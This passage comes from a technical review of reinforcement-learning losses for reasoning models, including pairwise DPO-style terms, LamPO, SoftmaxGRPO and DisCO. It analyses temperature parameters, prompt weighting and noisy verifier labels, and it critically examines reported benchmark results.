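so every pair has a factor near one half, whatever order the policy currently puts the outputs in. The coefficients reduce to wins minus losses, as they do at the first step from the reference policy. When $\beta$ is very large, the factor approaches 1 for every pair that the policy has in the wrong order and 0 for every pair in the right order. Only an exact tie keeps one half. The loss divided by $\beta$ then approaches $\max(0,-d)$, which charges a misordered pair for the distance by which the preferred output trails and charges a well-ordered pair nothing.

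The group of four shows both tendencies. With log-ratios of −1, 1, 0 and 0.5 for a, b, c and d, the five pairs have these logistic factors:

| Pair, preferred output first | Lead $d$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | −2 | 0.550 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| (a, c) | −1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| (a, d) | −1.5 | 0.537 | 0.818 | 0.999 |
| (b, d) | 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.378 | 0.076 |
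| (c, d) | −0.5 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.924 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the policy's own ordering hardly matters. Dividing the coefficients by $\beta$ to compare their pattern gives 0.322 for a, −0.012 for b, −0.002 for c and −0.307 for d, close to the 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3 of a plain count. At $\beta=5$ the same division gives 0.599, −0.185, −0.014 and −0.400. b's win over d now has almost no weight, because b is already ahead of d, and b's defeat by a has full weight.

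$\beta$ sets the lead beyond which the loss has little effect on a pair. The logistic factor falls to 0.1 when the lead reaches $2.2/\beta$. With $\beta=5$, that lead is 0.44, so the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's is 1.55 times its value under the reference policy. With $\beta=1$ the ratio must grow 9-fold, and with $\beta=0.1$ about 3.5 billion-fold. This agrees with DPO's derivation, in which a larger $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly.

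If $\beta$ is too small, the loss keeps pushing outputs apart long after the policy has learned their order, almost as it would without pair weights. If $\beta$ is too large, the loss stops pushing once the preferred output has a slight lead, and it gives nearly full weight to pairs that the reward model has ranked in the wrong order.

### Beta and the size of the gradient

Raising $\beta$ also makes the gradient larger. At the start of training every pair has the weight $\beta/2$, so the gradient at $\beta=5$ is 50 times the gradient at $\beta=0.1$. Later in training, raising $\beta$ can reduce the weight of a well-ordered pair, because one factor in the weight grows with $\beta$ while the other shrinks. The weight of (b, d), with its lead of 0.5, is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.38 at $\beta=1$. It peaks at 0.56 near $\beta=2.6$ and falls back to 0.38 at $\beta=5$. The weight of the misordered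 pair (a, b) grows from 0.88 at $\beta=1$ to 5.0 at $\beta=5$.

If the pairwise loss is the only loss, its overall size matters little with an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The size matters more when the pairwise loss is added to another loss, because $\beta$ then also affects how much each one contributes.

Suppose a trainer adds the all-pairs loss to GRPO with equal weight and treats output length the same way in both. GRPO averages over the four outputs, so it pushes a up with strength $1.31/4 \approx 0.33$ and b up with strength $0.40/4 = 0.10$. The pairwise loss adds 0.03 to the push on a at $\beta=0.1$, 0.49 at $\beta=1$ and 2.99 at $\beta=5$. For b, the second-best output, raising $\beta$ alone reverses the direction of the total push, which is 0.10 at $\beta=0.1$, almost exactly zero at $\beta=1$ and −0.82 at $\beta=5$.

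A sweep over $\beta$ with everything else fixed therefore changes both the pattern of the pair weights and the pairwise loss's share of the total. Making the weight of the pairwise loss proportional to $1/\beta$ would roughly separate these effects. Yari and Koto adjust that weight during training to keep the ratio between the pairwise loss and the GRPO loss within a target range. This controls the relative size of the losses, but not necessarily that of their gradients. When all log-ratios are zero, the pairwise loss is 0.69 for every $\beta$, while its gradient is proportional to $\beta$.

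### Beta with length-normalised scores

Published values of $\beta$ range from hundredths to 20, mostly because some methods sum log-ratios over tokens and others average them. If both outputs have the same length, dividing an averaging method's $\beta$ by that length gives the equivalent $\beta$ for a summing method. For example, an averaging method's $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.01 for outputs of 500 tokens, which is a tenth of the common DPO setting of 0.1, and to 0.0025 for outputs of 2,000 tokens. Comparing $\beta$ across methods therefore requires knowing whether each method sums or averages and how long its outputs are.

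Leng and colleagues average over tokens and tried $\beta$ at 2, 5, 10 and 15 in their experiments on stored outputs. For a 500-token output, these values are equivalent to 0.004 to 0.03 applied to the sum. The table gives the average mathematics score after the last training step. The comparison of averages, in the last row, compares the mean score of the preferred outputs with that of the rejected ones, instead of comparing separate pairs.

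| Model and loss | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, all pairs | 52.2 | 50.1 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, all pairs | 21.4 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 21.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, comparison of averages | 46.5 | 47.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 |

With the all-pairs loss, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.5 points lower at the largest $\beta$ than at the smallest. The smaller Gemma model scored about the same at every $\beta$, but it had started at 19.5 and gained little from any of the training. The loss that compares averages did better with a large $\beta$ at the end of training, although its best checkpoints differed by less than a point. Evidently, a good $\beta$ for one loss is not a good one for another, even with the same model and data.

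The fall in the first row may occur because the comparison stops contributing early when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=15$, the logistic factor drops to 0.1 once the preferred output leads by 0.15 per token, compared with 1.1 at $\beta=2$. Most of the training may then come from an extra term, included in all these runs, that raises the probability of the preferred outputs. The final score of 40.7 is close to the 40.4 that the same model reached when trained on the preferred outputs alone. Leng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they kept the learning rate the same for every $\beta$.

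### The beta study in AMIR-GRPO

Yari and Koto varied $\beta$ for all three of their models. They plot the change in accuracy from ordinary GRPO in a figure, and their text describes only the directions of the effects. Adding the pairwise term generally helped, but how much depended on $\beta$. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a small $\beta$, the 7-billion-parameter one with a moderate value, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a higher one. The best value also varied by benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was larger on the two hardest sets, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, than on the rest.

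Yari and Koto explain the pattern by the models' capacity and initial ability. They argue that a small, weak model gets noisy gradients from the comparisons, and a small $\beta$ keeps these from overwhelming the GRPO term, while an already strong model like Gemma benefits from a larger $\beta$. A small $\beta$ does reduce the pairwise term's share of the gradient, which supports the first part of this explanation. The part about Gemma is doubtful, because after GRPO training it scored below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all seven benchmarks and below the 3-billion-parameter one on five. Gemma may have been ahead before training, but three models from two families are too few to separate initial ability from other differences.

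The advantage of a larger $\beta$ on the hardest benchmarks may be partly noise. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives the variance of an average score over $k$ outputs for each of $Q$ problems as roughly $p(1-p)/(Qk)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and Yari and Koto generated eight outputs for each. At an accuracy of 5%, about what their models reached, the standard error is 1.4 points, so chance could easily change the ranking of several values of $\beta$.

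### LamPO's pairwise advantage

A trainer can also put the comparisons inside GRPO's advantage instead of adding a second loss. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, do this with

$$A_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(R_i-R_j)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the log-probability of the whole output under the old policy. The reward gap gives each comparison its direction and size, and the logistic factor weights it by how likely output $i$ is compared with output $j$. The rest of the method follows GRPO, with clipping, an average over tokens and a KL penalty. The algorithm also allows the trainer to normalise the advantages within the group afterwards, as GRPO does with rewards.

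As $\tau$ grows, every logistic factor approaches one half. Since the reward gaps of output $i$ add up to $G(R_i-\bar R)$, the advantage approaches

$$A_i\to\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

which is the mean-centred reward times a constant, 0.57 for a group of eight. With normalisation, the limit is exactly GRPO's advantage. LamPO can therefore differ from ordinary group-relative training only to the extent that its logistic factors differ from one half.

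### The reverse of DPO's weighting

When the factors differ, the preferred output gains more if it is already the likelier of the two. Take a pair with a reward gap of 1 and log-probabilities 3 nats apart (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). With $\tau=1.5$, the two logistic factors are 0.88 and 0.12. If the preferred output is likelier, the comparison adds 0.88 to its advantage and subtracts 0.12 from the rejected output's. If the rejected output is likelier, the comparison adds only 0.12 and subtracts 0.88.

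DPO gives the two outputs of a pair equal and opposite pushes, which are strong while the order is wrong and fade once it is right. In LamPO, the two factors always add up to 1, so the total push from a pair depends only on its reward gap. The policy's probabilities determine only how that push is split between the two outputs, with most of it going to the likelier one. When the better output is the unlikely one, LamPO mainly pushes the worse output down and does little to raise the better one.

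*LambdaPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version by the same team dated one day before, presents the same formula as "self-annealing", with a contribution that decays once the policy ranks a pair correctly. The formula does the opposite, because the factor on a preferred output approaches 1 as its lead grows. The paper also predicts that the gradient of the logistic factor will produce a strong correction when the policy confidently prefers the worse output. But its algorithm computes the factor from the old policy and treats the advantage as a constant, so no gradient passes through the factor. LambdaRank, the web-search method behind the name, gives misordered pairs the larger weight, as DPO does.

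### Tau and the length of outputs

LamPO's scores are summed log-probabilities, without division by length or a reference policy, so they depend heavily on output length. At an average token probability of 0.8, an output with 67 more tokens than another has a log-probability about 15 nats lower. With LamPO's default $\tau$ of 1.5, a difference of 15 nats gives a logistic factor of $\sigma(10)$, or 0.99995, for the likelier output and nearly 0 for the other.

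Suppose a, b, c and d have log-probabilities of −145, −100, −130 and −115. Output a is the best of the four but also the least likely, perhaps because it is the longest. All its factors are nearly zero, so its advantage is nearly zero too. The advantages of b, c and d are 0.23, −0.23 and −0.57. As $\tau$ grows large, a's advantage approaches 0.38, the highest of the four, but raising $\tau$ from 1.5 to 7 increases it only to 0.03.

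Normalising within the group softens this, because it subtracts the negative mean. The advantages become 0.48, 1.27, −0.31 and −1.44, compared with GRPO's 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43. The two methods give the bad outputs nearly the same advantages, but LamPO gives the second-best output more than twice the advantage of the best one.

The effect can be more drastic with right-or-wrong rewards. In a group of eight whose two correct outputs are the longest and least likely, each correct output has an advantage of about zero and each incorrect one has −2/7. Training then pushes down the probability of the incorrect outputs but doesn't directly raise that of the correct ones. If the correct outputs are the most likely, each has an advantage of 6/7 and the incorrect ones have zero. With normalisation, both cases give the same advantages as GRPO, 1.73 for correct outputs and −0.58 for incorrect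 ones. It therefore matters a great deal whether the experiments used normalisation, which neither version of the paper specifies.

Real outputs can differ in length by far more than 67 tokens. *LambdaPO* shows one geometry problem on which GRPO's model used about 8,000 tokens and LambdaPO's about 4,000. At the same average token probability, their log-probabilities would differ by about 890 nats, so a $\tau$ in the single digits makes no practical difference to the factor. Dividing the log-probabilities by length, as AMIR-GRPO does, would bring the differences into a range where $\tau$ has an effect, though $\tau$ would then need to be much smaller.

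### LamPO's experiments

Yuan and colleagues trained three small models on Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of about 350,000 questions with verified reasoning, using groups of eight outputs and a $\tau$ of 1.5. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a ROUGE-L score between 0 and 1. ROUGE-L measures how much text an output shares, in the same order, with a reference solution. Adding it gives wrong answers partial credit and separates correct ones from each other, so most pairs differ in reward.

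The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | LamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.35 | 51.42 | 53.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.18 | 75.40 | 77.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.08 | 55.35 | 56.88 |

LamPO has a higher average than GRPO for every model, by 1.5 to 2.2 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were 4.59 points on AIME 2024, 2.16 on AIME 2025, 0.90 on MATH-500 and 1.08 on GPQA-Diamond. The two AIME sets, which have only 60 problems in total, account for 77% of the average gain.

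Discrepancies between the two versions of the paper raise doubts about the figures. *LambdaPO* gives the same GRPO scores as *LamPO* for both Qwen models but names different training data, OpenR1-Math-220k and GSM8K. For Phi-4-mini on AIME 2024, *LambdaPO* reports GRPO ahead, 48.33 to 47.71, while *LamPO* reports it behind, 47.33 to 49.33. *LamPO*'s printed GRPO average of 55.35 is consistent with the older score of 48.33, but the four scores it lists average 55.10.

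*LamPO* also compares the method with five other reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen3-1.7B. Its scores for SimpleRL-Zoo, PRIME and RLPR are identical on all four benchmarks to *LambdaPO*'s scores for its own method at $\tau$ of 0.5, 2 and 5. The GSPO scores match the run at $\tau=1$ except for a difference of 0.05 on one benchmark. The DAPO scores match the run at $\tau=0.1$ on two benchmarks and are exactly one point higher on the other two. Neither version explains the overlap, and without an explanation these rows cannot count as evidence that LamPO beats other methods.

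*LambdaPO* reports that the GRPO baseline's reward collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,200 of about 1,800, while the pairwise version's reward stayed stable. The pairwise version may be more stable, or the baseline's settings may have been poor. The published GRPO scores are higher than those of the untrained models, so they presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse, but the paper does not explain how the team chose it.

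### The tau study and thirty problems

*LamPO* tests four values of $\tau$ on Qwen3-1.7B:

| $\tau$ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.33 | 89.60 |
| 1.5 | 46.67 | 90.20 |
| 5 | 44.66 | 89.40 |
| 7 | 44.00 | 89.00 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a small $\tau$ makes the weights too sensitive and a large one makes them too flat. The curve fits this explanation, but scores on AIME 2024 vary by only 2.67 points, less than the 3.33 points that one of its 30 problems is worth. On MATH-500 they vary by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500.

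AIME scores vary by more than this without any change in training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing only the seed shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 percentage points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a different training method, calls a three-point gain from a single evaluation run "usually noise". It adds that AIME 2024 is partly in pre-training data, and that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models.

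Averaging over many outputs per problem reduces the noise, but neither version of the paper reports how many were used. With 16 outputs per problem and an accuracy of 45%, the formula from *The Markovian Thinker* gives a standard error of 2.3 points for one score and 3.2 for the difference between two. The formula treats all problems as equally hard, so it somewhat overstates the sampling noise on a fixed set of problems. But it leaves out the variation between training runs, which can't be measured by sampling repeatedly from one trained model.

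In the earlier version's sweep, the averages over the four benchmarks are 51.38, 51.87, 52.09, 53.03, 52.04 and 51.74 for $\tau$ of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, with GRPO at 51.42. The best value is again 1.5, but all the others are within 0.7 points of GRPO. Comparing the highest of six noisy scores with a single GRPO score favours the new method even if $\tau$ has no effect. *LambdaPO* also reports that performance at $\tau=7$ falls back to GRPO's level and attributes this to flat weights. Yet for two outputs 15 nats apart, the factor at $\tau=7$ is still 0.90, far from the 0.5 that would recover GRPO.

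### The effect of the ROUGE-L reward

Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B without the ROUGE-L reward and describe the pairwise advantage as the main source of the improvement. The two benchmarks they report give different answers:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.08 | 89.30 |
| LamPO without ROUGE-L | 45.33 | 89.20 |
| LamPO with ROUGE-L | 46.67 | 90.20 |

Without the extra reward, LamPO scores 0.10 points below GRPO on MATH-500, so its whole gain there disappears. On AIME 2024, it keeps 3.25 points of its 4.59-point gain, or about one problem. MATH-500 is more reliable because it has many more problems, although its scores are so high that they leave little room for improvement.

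How to read the table depends on whether the GRPO baseline received the ROUGE-L reward. *LamPO* applies the same sampling and optimisation settings to both methods but doesn't specify the baseline's reward. *LambdaPO* gives conflicting evidence. Its diagram of the two methods shows GRPO with a standard reward and the overlap score as an addition in the new method, but its description of the experiments claims that the comparison isolates the pairwise part.

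If GRPO trained on correctness alone, the main results combine the effects of the pairwise advantage and the extra reward. The middle row is then the fair test of the pairwise advantage, and it shows no gain on MATH-500 and an uncertain gain on AIME 2024. If GRPO also received the extra reward, the main comparison is fair, and the gain of 0.90 on MATH-500 comes from the pairwise advantage. Running GRPO with each version of the reward over a few seeds would settle the question.

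### A temperature on rewards

In LamPO, $\tau$ has to compete with log-probability differences that grow with length. A temperature applied to the rewards avoids this, because rewards usually have a known, limited range. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with

$$w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}},\qquad A_i=G\,w_i-1$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1, so the advantages sum to zero. The advantages don't depend on the probabilities that the policy gives to the outputs. For rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, setting $\tau=1$ gives advantages of 0.62, 0.09, −0.20 and −0.51, which are fairly close to the mean-centred rewards. Setting $\tau=0.1$ gives 2.92, −0.93, −1.00 and −1.00. At this lower $\tau$, the best output gets almost all the weight, and the method pushes the second-best down nearly as hard as the worst.

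For large $\tau$, the advantage approaches $(R_i-\bar R)/\tau$. Like LamPO's, this is the mean-centred reward up to scale, but the scale shrinks towards zero as $\tau$ grows. As with $\beta$, changing $\tau$ therefore changes both how the advantages compare across outputs and their overall size relative to the KL penalty. Hernandez and colleagues note that, in practice, a smaller $\tau$ needs a tighter limit on how far the policy moves, through a stronger KL penalty, a narrower clipping range or fewer updates per batch. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 or 0.3 in their main experiments.

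GRPO also has such a temperature, although no one sets it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) interprets group methods as moving the policy towards a softmax of the rewards, with a temperature determined by how each method normalises its advantages. For GRPO, the temperature is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards and a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four outputs are correct, 0.43 when two are, and 0.33 when only one is. GRPO therefore separates right from wrong outputs most sharply in groups where nearly all outputs have the same result.

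## How pair counts weight prompts and outputs

A full ranking of eight outputs gives 28 pairs. If a checker only marks outputs correct or incorrect, a group of $G$ outputs with $k$ correct gives $k(G-k)$ pairs. For eight outputs, that is 7 pairs when one or seven are correct, 12 when two or six are, 15 when three or five are, and 16 when four are. Prompts in a training batch can therefore supply different numbers of pairs, and outputs in the same group can appear in different numbers of pairs. The way the loss averages the pairs determines which prompts and outputs have the most influence on an update.

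### Averaging over the batch or within each group

Yari and Koto average over all the pairs in a batch, whereas Leng and colleagues average within each group first, so that every group counts equally. Suppose two prompts each have a group of eight outputs, with one correct output in the first group and four in the second. Pairing each correct output with each incorrect one gives 7 pairs for the first group and 16 for the second. Batch averaging then gives the groups about 30% and 70% of the weight, while group averaging gives each 50%.

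GRPO also weights prompts, although it forms no pairs. With right-or-wrong rewards, its initial gradient for each prompt points in the same direction as that of the all-pairs loss, and the methods differ only in the factor that multiplies the contrast between correct and incorrect outputs. GRPO's factor is the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that omitting the division by the standard deviation squares this factor, giving $k(G-k)/G^2$. Mean-centring alone therefore weights prompts in proportion to their number of pairs and splits the weight between the two prompts 30 to 70, while GRPO splits it about 40 to 60.

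The table gives each group's weight relative to an evenly split group of eight.

| Correct outputs | Pairs | Batch averaging, or mean-centring alone | GRPO | Group averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These weights apply at the first step, when all log-ratios are zero. Later, under either kind of pair averaging, a prompt's weight falls once the policy has separated the prompt's correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

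Batch averaging also makes a prompt's weight depend on the rest of the batch. If only one of 32 groups has any pairs, that group determines the whole pairwise gradient, whereas averaging over all 32 groups would give it a weight of 1/32. Graded rewards widen the differences in weight between prompts, because one group can supply 28 pairs and another only a few. A reward margin reduces the weight of prompts whose outputs have similar scores.

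### Two meanings of difficulty bias

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, derive these prompt weights for the expected objective. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $p(1-p)$ for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A prompt solved 10% of the time gets 60% of the weight of a prompt solved half the time under GRPO, and 36% without the division. They call this difficulty bias and argue that it wastes opportunities to learn from the rare successes on a prompt solved one time in ten and from the remaining mistakes on a prompt solved nine times in ten.

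The Dr. GRPO paper had used the same term for nearly the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts too much weight. The two complaints use different standards. If the goal is to raise average accuracy, the exact gradient weights the contrast for a prompt with success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)$, because the success rate on a prompt that the model almost always fails responds slowly to changes in the policy. GRPO multiplies this weight by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which Bay and Yearick calculate as about 4.6 for a prompt solved 5% of the time and 2 for one solved half the time. The resulting weight, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is still too small for the hard prompt if the standard is equal weight for every prompt.

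Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difference is smaller because all eight outputs for such a problem often have the same reward.

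For the same reason, weighting groups equally does not weight prompts equally. With eight outputs per group, a prompt solved 5% of the time produces a mixed group only 34% of the time, compared with 99% for a prompt solved half the time. Over many groups, the harder prompt gets 19% of the easier prompt's weight with mean-centring alone, 25% with GRPO and 34% with group averaging.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives a further argument for raising the weight of hard prompts. In any mixed group of eight, at least 12.5% of the outputs are correct. If the policy's true success rate is 5%, the group mean is therefore too high and the advantage of a correct output too low. That advantage is at most 0.875 instead of 0.95 without division by the standard deviation, and at most 2.65 instead of 4.36 with it. This bias affects mixed groups considered on their own, but when averaged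 over all groups, including those with uniform rewards, the mean-centred gradient is correct up to the constant factor $(G-1)/G$.

### DisCO's objective

Li and colleagues propose to drop the prompt weight altogether. Their basic objective, which training maximises, is

$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+,\,y^-}\big[\ell\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is a correct output, $y^-$ an incorrect one and $s$ a score computed from the policy. The inner average runs over the pairs of one prompt, as in group averaging. The objective is modelled on AUC, a measure from classification that gives the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one. For $\ell$ the method uses the score difference itself, so all pairs in a group have equal weight. The score is either the average log-probability per token or the average ratio of each token's current probability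 to its probability at sampling. DisCO doesn't clip these ratios. It limits updates with a penalty that applies only once the policy has moved more than a set distance from the old policy.

The full DisCO method also changes the weights of incorrect outputs. Suppose one correct output scores 0.5, one incorrect output scores 0.9 and 99 other incorrect outputs score 0.001. The correct output wins 99% of its comparisons, but a wrong answer still scores highest. DisCO therefore weights each incorrect output in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score, so that training lowers the highest-scoring ones most.

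Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models on about 40,300 mathematics problems, using groups of eight outputs. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using 16 outputs per problem and each method's best checkpoint. TRPA is an earlier method that trains on correct and incorrect outputs with a DPO loss and gives prompts equal weight.

| Method | Prompt weight | 1.5B model | 7B model |
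|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.6% | 51.3% |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | $p(1-p)$ | 44.3% | 57.5% |
| DAPO, without resampling | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 47.3% | 57.0% |
| TRPA | Equal | 47.0% | 57.8% |
| DisCO, probability ratio | Equal | 52.4% | 62.7% |
| DisCO, log-probability | Equal | 53.3% | 62.5% |

DisCO's better version beat GRPO by 7.6 points with the smaller model and 3.5 with the larger one. Equal prompt weights probably explain only part of this, because TRPA also has them and was 1.3 points ahead of GRPO with the smaller model and 1.4 behind with the larger. Clipping seems to matter more. When Li and colleagues put clipping back into the basic version of DisCO, the model's outputs lost their variety and its accuracy fell.

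A more direct test removed only the prompt weight from GRPO. During training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with only correct outputs rose faster than under ordinary GRPO, and the share with only incorrect outputs was lower. This supports weighting prompts equally, though the test measured training progress rather than accuracy on the benchmarks.

It is less clear that the extra weight on high-scoring incorrect outputs helps. Li and colleagues found that it improved the average in every setting, but by their own formulas it should have changed little. Every probability ratio starts at exactly 1 and stays close to it under the limit on updates, so with their $\tau$ of 1 the incorrect outputs have almost equal weights. Average log-probabilities per token probably differ by a few tenths at most, and the method divides them by a $\tau$ of 10, so weights based on them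 should also be almost equal. This is consistent with their finding that results hardly depended on $\tau$. Unless the code differs from the formulas, variation between runs may explain the improvement.

### Changing only the prompt weights

*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) equalises the prompt weights within GRPO by dividing the mean-centred rewards by their mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the group mean, instead of the standard deviation. The absolute values of a group's advantages then add up to $G$. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct output has an advantage of $G/(2k)$ and an incorrect one $-G/(2(G-k))$. This multiplies every mixed group's contrast by one half, as does the first step of the group-averaged all-pairs loss with $\beta=1$, if both methods treat output length the same way.

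In an ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model, weighting prompts equally raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.71 to 38.65, with gains on all six. Giving harder prompts up to 1.65 times the weight of easier ones raised the average further, to 39.79. Dai and colleagues changed one component at a time, so these results isolate the effect of prompt weights better than the comparison between DisCO and GRPO does.

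A smaller replication found no such gain. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with four GRPO variants, using two random seeds for each. One variant divides by the group mean, which weights a prompt by its share of incorrect outputs and so favours hard prompts more than equal weights do. The variants' average scores ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO, which gives hard prompts the least weight, scored highest, but its lead over ordinary GRPO was no larger than the difference between seeds. The runs lasted only 80 steps, so they can't rule out a benefit in longer training.

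There is also a statistical case for favouring evenly split groups. *DIVA-GRPO* (2026) argues that the gradients from these groups align best with the ideal update, and rewrites problems to keep about half of the outputs correct. If the gradients of all outputs are equally noisy and independent, a group with one correct output estimates the contrast between correct and incorrect outputs with 2.3 times the variance of an evenly split group. Weighting each group by the inverse of its variance would give weights proportional to $k(G-k)$, the number of pairs. This would be the best weighting if all prompts gave estimates of the same contrast, but the model may learn something from a hard prompt that it can't learn from easier ones.

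### The weight of single outputs

If one of eight outputs is correct, it appears in all seven pairs, and each incorrect output appears in only one. If seven are correct, the incorrect one appears in all seven pairs.

An incorrect output appears in the fewest pairs when correct outputs are rare, which suggests that its penalty is weakest then. Yari and Koto argue the opposite, that repeated comparisons strengthen the penalty on poor outputs when few outputs are correct. The table shows how strongly each method penalizes one incorrect output at the first step, scaled so that the methods agree when half the outputs are correct.

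| Correct outputs in a group of eight | Pairs per incorrect output | Batch averaging | GRPO | Group averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.031 | −0.047 | −0.071 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 7 | 7 | −0.219 | −0.331 | −0.500 |

In a group with one correct output, batch averaging, which AMIR-GRPO uses, pushes each incorrect output down less strongly than GRPO does. Group averaging pushes each incorrect output down about 1.5 times as strongly as GRPO does, but it also strengthens the push on the correct output by the same factor. In all three columns, the correct output is pushed up seven times as strongly as each incorrect output is pushed down.

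AMIR-GRPO adds its pairwise term to GRPO, so the total penalty on an incorrect output rises. A larger learning rate would have the same effect at the first step. Later, the logistic factor can put more weight on incorrect outputs that the policy has made too likely, but it can at most double a pair's starting weight.

Graded rewards create repeated comparisons when correct outputs are rare, but some of these comparisons favour one incorrect output over another. Suppose a group of eight has one correct output, with a reward of 3.9 under AMIR-GRPO's scheme, and seven incorrect ones, with rewards spread evenly from 1.9 down to 1.0 according to their stated confidence. With a reward margin of 0.1, all 28 pairs count. The least confident incorrect output wins six comparisons and loses one, while the correct output wins all seven, so pair counting initially pushes the incorrect output up 5/7 as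 strongly as the correct one. GRPO pushes it up only 7% as strongly, because its reward is 0.14 above the group mean and the correct output's is 2.14 above. A margin of 1 would leave only the seven pairs that contain the correct output.

### Mistaken labels in nearly uniform groups

Giving more weight to the only output marked correct in a group helps if it is a real success on a hard problem, but does harm if the checker accepted it by mistake. Such mistakes matter most in nearly uniform groups. Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and, by mistake, 1% of incorrect ones. About 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, compared with about half on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time.

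A wrongly accepted output also has more influence when fewer of the other outputs are correct. If four of eight outputs are correct and the checker wrongly accepts a fifth, the fifth is preferred in three pairs. If none is correct and the checker wrongly accepts one, that output is preferred in seven. The training signal raising its probability is then 2.3 times as strong as in the first case with batch averaging, 3.4 times with GRPO and 5 times with group averaging.

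Guessing causes a similar problem even when the checker marks answers correctly. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and GRPO rewards a lucky guess as much as a reasoned answer. Even in a set of about 7,400 mathematics problems with free-form answers, always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. Their method, SignBalance, gives every correct output the same advantage and scales the incorrect ones so that each group's advantages sum to zero. A prompt's weight is then proportional to its share of correct outputs. Compared with a prompt that has four correct outputs out of eight, a prompt with one gets a quarter of the weight and a prompt with seven gets 1.75 times the weight.

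With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 36.61 on eight benchmarks, compared with 34.24 for GRPO. It scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, but 3.0 points lower on MATH-500, where guessing rarely works. This pattern fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. However, DAPO averaged 36.27 with the same advantage formula as GRPO, so a similar gain is possible without changing how correct outputs are weighted.

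Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a pattern. Hou reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, and GRPO kept 91% and 106% of its usual gain in the two runs. With 30% reversed, it kept 61% and 83% on a different set of test problems. With a checker that tested only the answer's format, GRPO kept 30% and 16%, because the model learned the format instead of the mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

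According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors in verdicts shrink the expected mean-centred gradient by the same factor for every prompt. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the factor is 0.8, so the relative weights of prompts stay the same. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot cancel this shrinkage exactly, although Hou argues that it does, because wrong verdicts also increase the standard deviation of groups with mostly correct or mostly incorrect outputs. With very large groups, GRPO's gradient would keep 80% of its size for a prompt solved half the time, but only 66% for one solved an eighth of the time.

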